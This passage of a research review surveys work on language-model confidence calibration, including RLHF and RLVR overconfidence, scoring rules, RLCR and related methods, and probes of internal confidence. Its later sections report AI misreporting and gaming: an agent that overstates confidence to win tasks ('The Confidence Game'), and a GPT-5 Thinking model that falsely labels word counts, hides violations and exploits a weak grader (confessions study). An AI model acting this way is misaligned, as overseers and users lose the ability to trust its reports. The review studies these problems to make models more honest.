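Both fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C, reduced the ECE with little or no loss of accuracy, but neither made the model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC was 0.58 after ordinary RLHF, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C. On maths problems answered without written working, the model trained with PPO-C got only 10% right, and its ECE was still 0.80.

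The formula for PPO-C explains part of the difficulty. For any given response, the reward is linear in *s*, so the best confidence to state is always 100% or 0%. Under a proper scoring rule, a model that estimates a 60% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 60%, but PPO-C gives it no such incentive. Both repairs also use the reward model's assessment of quality as a stand-in for correctness, rather than using correct answers in training.

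### Confidence in its own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effects of training from those of the chat format. It compares the original and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant and often includes RLHF.

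Measured by token probabilities, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points with instruction tuning, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points. The ECE increase ranged from 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma. Putting the questions in chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points on average.

The researchers then showed each model a question with an answer, either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

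Some of this bias would be reasonable in ordinary use. A model that gets 70% of four-option questions right should trust an answer it chose more than one picked at random. In this test, though, the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones. The bias also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions, which had no options. Calibration improved when the researchers presented the model's answer as the user's, so a developer can reduce overconfidence without retraining the model.

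In all six instruction-tuned models, stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True). In chat format, the average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for P(True). Stated percentages were also worse in the original models, with an average ECE of 0.39 compared with 0.10 for P(True), so later training cannot be the only reason that stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

Tian and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, but the two studies tested different things. Tian and colleagues got their clearest gains with large commercial models and mixed results with the one open-weight model they tried. They also measured confidence only in the answer a model gave, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, right or wrong.

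Suppose a model picks the right answer on 75% of four-option questions and states 80% confidence in any answer it is asked about. If researchers ask only about the answers it chose, the ECE is 5 points. If they ask about all four options, only a quarter of the answers are right and the ECE is 55 points. The second test is harsher, but it is closer to asking a chatbot to check a claim that may well be false.

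### Newer models

More recent models can do much better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. These were split evenly between spatial reasoning, precise calculations, particular words in well-known texts, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models scored worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

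That benchmark is a strange one for a model that gets most questions right. A more informative comparison is the score a model would get by stating its own overall accuracy every time, which can be worked out from the published results:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
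| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five models that did worse than calibrated guessing, but its confidence still carried some information. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better by giving the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so calibration does not necessarily improve with each release.

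The mix of questions probably helped the best models, because a model can score well partly by recognising that nobody could know the colour of the kiosk. That takes less self-knowledge than spotting a mistake in its own calculation.

Models can still be extremely overconfident about problems at the edge of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, and its ECE was 0.513.

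The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70.

The selection exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat. A forecaster that errs equally in both directions will still look overconfident if it keeps only the problems it rates highly, because many of those will be ones it overrated. The model also made its forecasts before attempting a solution, so they are closer to P(IK) than to confidence in a finished answer. But a 51-point gap is too large to attribute to selection alone without evidence that the model's other forecasts were far too low.

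*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small test in which current models differed in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy, even on easy questions. On a chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98% and its accuracy 97%. Claude Fable 5 was just as accurate but had an average confidence of 89%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% confidence and got 84% right.

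Developers could publish such figures themselves, since many of their standard tests already have answer keys. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these documents reported calibration, although OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included it and shown how RLHF affected it.

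## Can training make stated confidence accurate, and does that make it honest?

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train many recent models to reason at length before answering. A program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The reward doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds, so nothing discourages it from stating 100% confidence in a guess. RLHF reward models favour confident answers, but RLVR can produce overconfidence even with a perfect checker.

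### Benchmarks reward guessing too

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models have the same flaw. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit.

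This can put the less reliable model ahead. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

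Their remedy is to state the scoring in the question. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. When the questions stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, because it could guess when wrong answers lost no points.

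Kalai and colleagues cite Lin's paper as an example of having a model state a probability. They prefer to test whether a model answers and declines at the right times, partly because probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain" of a birthday. But a reader who sees only an answer can tell that the model's confidence passed some threshold, but not by how much.

### A reward for accurate confidence

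Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the reward for a right answer and subtract a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, then:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)], which simplifies to *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The penalty (*q* − *p*)² is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The *p*² term grows with that chance, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

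RLCR does not stop a model from guessing. An answer with a 20% chance of being right still gets an average reward of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence, while an answer that is certain to be wrong gets zero if the model states 0%. Unlike RLVR, RLCR gives the model a higher average reward for labelling the guess as a guess.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive with the Brier penalty but not with a logarithmic one, although both penalties are proper scoring rules. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is *p* + *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), where *p* is the chance that the answer is right and *q* is the stated confidence. A surely wrong answer stated at 0% scores 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at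 50%, scores about −0.19. An honest attempt would score higher than a deliberate mistake only if its chance of being right were above about 65%.

RLCR is the kind of training that Lin and colleagues had thought more principled than their own. Damani and colleagues cite the Lin team's experiment among earlier methods, and name two later reinforcement-learning methods, including SaySelf, as the closest to RLCR.

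### What RLCR achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create real uncertainty. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

The table also includes a classifier, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last three columns show averages over six other datasets.

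| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: AUC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

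The RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate and its AUC is at chance, which is how it would have scored by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with accuracy about one point lower than RLVR's. On the other datasets it halved the original model's calibration error, but the remaining 21 points is a large error.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

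They also tested whether the model's confidence was coherent. If a question has only one right answer, a coherent model's confidence in the different answers it gives should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On less familiar questions they were often higher, though not as high as the RLVR model's.

### A handful of favourite numbers

Later work found that models trained this way use only a few confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show that this pattern begins before reinforcement learning. In the three models they examined, stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and it was also high for wrong answers.

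This is hard to change with reinforcement learning because a model learns only from the responses it produces. A model that almost never states 30% confidence is almost never rewarded for stating it when 30% is accurate. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model states that value less often. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

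Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence label halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 80% and the wrong ones 30%. In the GPT-3 experiment, right and wrong answers to the same type of question got the same label. CalibSFT also uses every label value equally often, so the model practices using the whole scale.

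In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between the two figures. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for having been confident in its reasoning. This reduced calibration error, but the model no longer gets the most reward by stating its true probability of being right. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest average reward by stating about 48% confidence in its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence.

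*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDO, a method that reads a model's confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of asking the model to write a number. If the high-confidence token is three times as probable as the low-confidence one, the confidence is 75%. Because this figure varies smoothly, training can adjust it directly rather than relying on the model to try different numbers.

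The table compares each remedy with RLCR in the same study. The studies used different questions, so the rows don't show which remedy is best.

| Remedy | Model | ECE on familiar kinds of question: RLCR | With remedy | ECE on unfamiliar kinds: RLCR | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Qwen3-8B | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
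| RL-ARC | Qwen3-8B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| CREDO (maths) | Qwen3-8B | 0.159 | 0.094 (one run) | 0.170 | 0.117 |

Finer-grained confidence helps anyone deciding which answers to accept. On maths problems, RLCR gave 15 possible cut-off points and CREDO gave 372. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 91.0% were right with RLCR and 96.2% with CREDO.

CREDO's success is also evidence that words aren't the best way to measure a model's uncertainty, although chatbot users rarely see token probabilities. Fan and colleagues found that even RLCR's written numbers lose information. Averaging all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, raised its AUC on maths from 0.83 to 0.85.

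### Is the model reporting its own state?

The separate classifier reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 on HotpotQA using only the question and the written solution, with no access to the RLVR model's internal state. A low calibration error therefore cannot by itself show that a model's stated confidence reflects its internal state. The GPT-3 experiment did not include a separate classifier for comparison.

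RLCR did sort right answers from wrong ones better than the classifier on unfamiliar datasets, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answer. But when they trained on maths, the classifier did better on maths problems, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

A more direct test compares the model's words with its internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls a match between the two "faithful calibration". The paper scores a response as 1 minus the average gap between how certain each sentence sounds and how confident the model is internally. A perfect match scores 1, and wording unrelated to internal confidence scores 0.5.

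Faithful calibration and ordinary calibration can conflict. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 90% in answers that are right only half the time. Stating 90% would be faithful but overconfident, while stating 50% would be calibrated but unfaithful. The average RLCR reward would be 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.09 for stating 90%. Training might correct the internal estimate as well as the statement, or it might only teach the model to state a different number. The reward depends on the outcome, so it would be the same in both cases.

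To find out, researchers train probes on models' internal activations. Several recent studies found better information inside models than in what they say:

- *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.
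- *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The AUC was 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than chance.
- *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe to estimate a model's accuracy, then adjusted its activations so that its stated confidence matched. Calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

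These results suggest that much overconfidence comes from models misreporting their uncertainty, which training might fix. But a probe can find information that the model itself doesn't use, as in the GPT-3 experiment. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides better evidence that models have a confidence estimate to report. It found that both reasoning and non-reasoning models store an estimate while answering and later retrieve it.

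An honest report of that internal confidence might still be a poor guide to errors. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a measure based on token probabilities. The two measures captured largely different parts of the internal signal. The activations therefore contained more information about confidence than the model expressed, but they were weak predictors of whether its answer was right, with an AUC of only 0.59.

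It is also unclear which internal signal an honest model should report. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it changed with the number of turns rather than with the evidence.

Training can strengthen the link between a model's internal signals and the confidence it states. After calibration training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B's stated confidence followed its internal states more closely. Many errors moved from high confidence to low, but the model did not simply lower its confidence everywhere. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains for this link directly. It uses a calibrated probe to read a confidence score from a reasoning model's activations, trains the model to state that score, and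 then removes the probe. This comes closer than RLCR to honesty as Lin and colleagues define it, because the training target comes from inside the model.

### Questions without an answer key

Proper scoring rewards a model for stating its internal estimate, if that estimate is its best prediction. But both proper scoring and calibrating a probe require answers that someone can check.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on RLCR, propose training models to be consistent with themselves, which often requires no answer key. They treat calibration as one case of a model's description of itself matching its behaviour. For example, a trainer could check whether a model that states 70% confidence in an answer gives that answer in about seven of ten attempts. But a model that states 100% confidence in a misconception and repeats it ten times would also pass,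 so trainers would still need to check the facts.

When a model forecasts a 70% chance that an event will happen, the trainer can score the forecast once the outcome is known. This extends proper scoring to questions that nobody can answer at the time, such as the economic forecasts that Lin and colleagues had in mind. The trainer has to wait a long time to score forecasts of distant events, and can't score answers to questions that are never clearly settled.

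Forecasting models also report their internal confidence poorly. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes recovered a well-calibrated estimate from a model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. The estimate was present, and the forecast largely settled, before the model wrote any reasoning. Probes also detected the influence of evidence that the model left out of its written reasoning. The study concludes that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". It leaves open whether training the model to state the probe's estimate would sharpen or damage the internal signal.

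### When a model gains by misreporting

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the model has nothing else to gain from the number it states. *The Confidence Game* (2026) examines an AI agent that repeatedly reports its confidence to a user, who decides whether to give it a task and only partly observes the results. The paper shows that the agent can have an incentive to distort its reports, even if its internal confidence is well calibrated.

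That incentive can matter even when it is weak. Suppose a user gives an agent a task only if it states at least 80% confidence, and its true chance of success is 60%. Under RLCR's reward, stating 80% instead of 60% lowers the agent's expected reward by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. If the agent gains more than 0.04 from getting the task, it does better by overstating its confidence. *The Confidence Game* is a theoretical model, so it gives a reason for misreporting but doesn't show how often current systems misreport for that reason.

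### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from task performance. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a "confession" that listed the instructions it should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty and completeness. Admitting to a broken rule or a shortcut did not reduce the reward for the original answer. In a related post, OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

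Confessions cover much more than the chance that an answer is wrong. In one example, the model had to write sentences of alternating lengths. It falsely labelled its sentences with the required word counts, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed about a fifth of its violations.

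The training does not need an answer key showing whether the model complied. OpenAI instead assumes that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one the reward model would accept. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak scoring of its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all of its violations.

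That result supports the assumption when confessing has no bad consequences for the model. The assumption might not hold if the model expects a confession to lead to retraining or loss of access, or if it can invent a convincing story more easily than the reward model can check it. The experiments were also small, and OpenAI describes them as a proof of concept. Most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused and did not realise it had made a mistake, and rewarding honesty cannot make a model report an error it has not detected.
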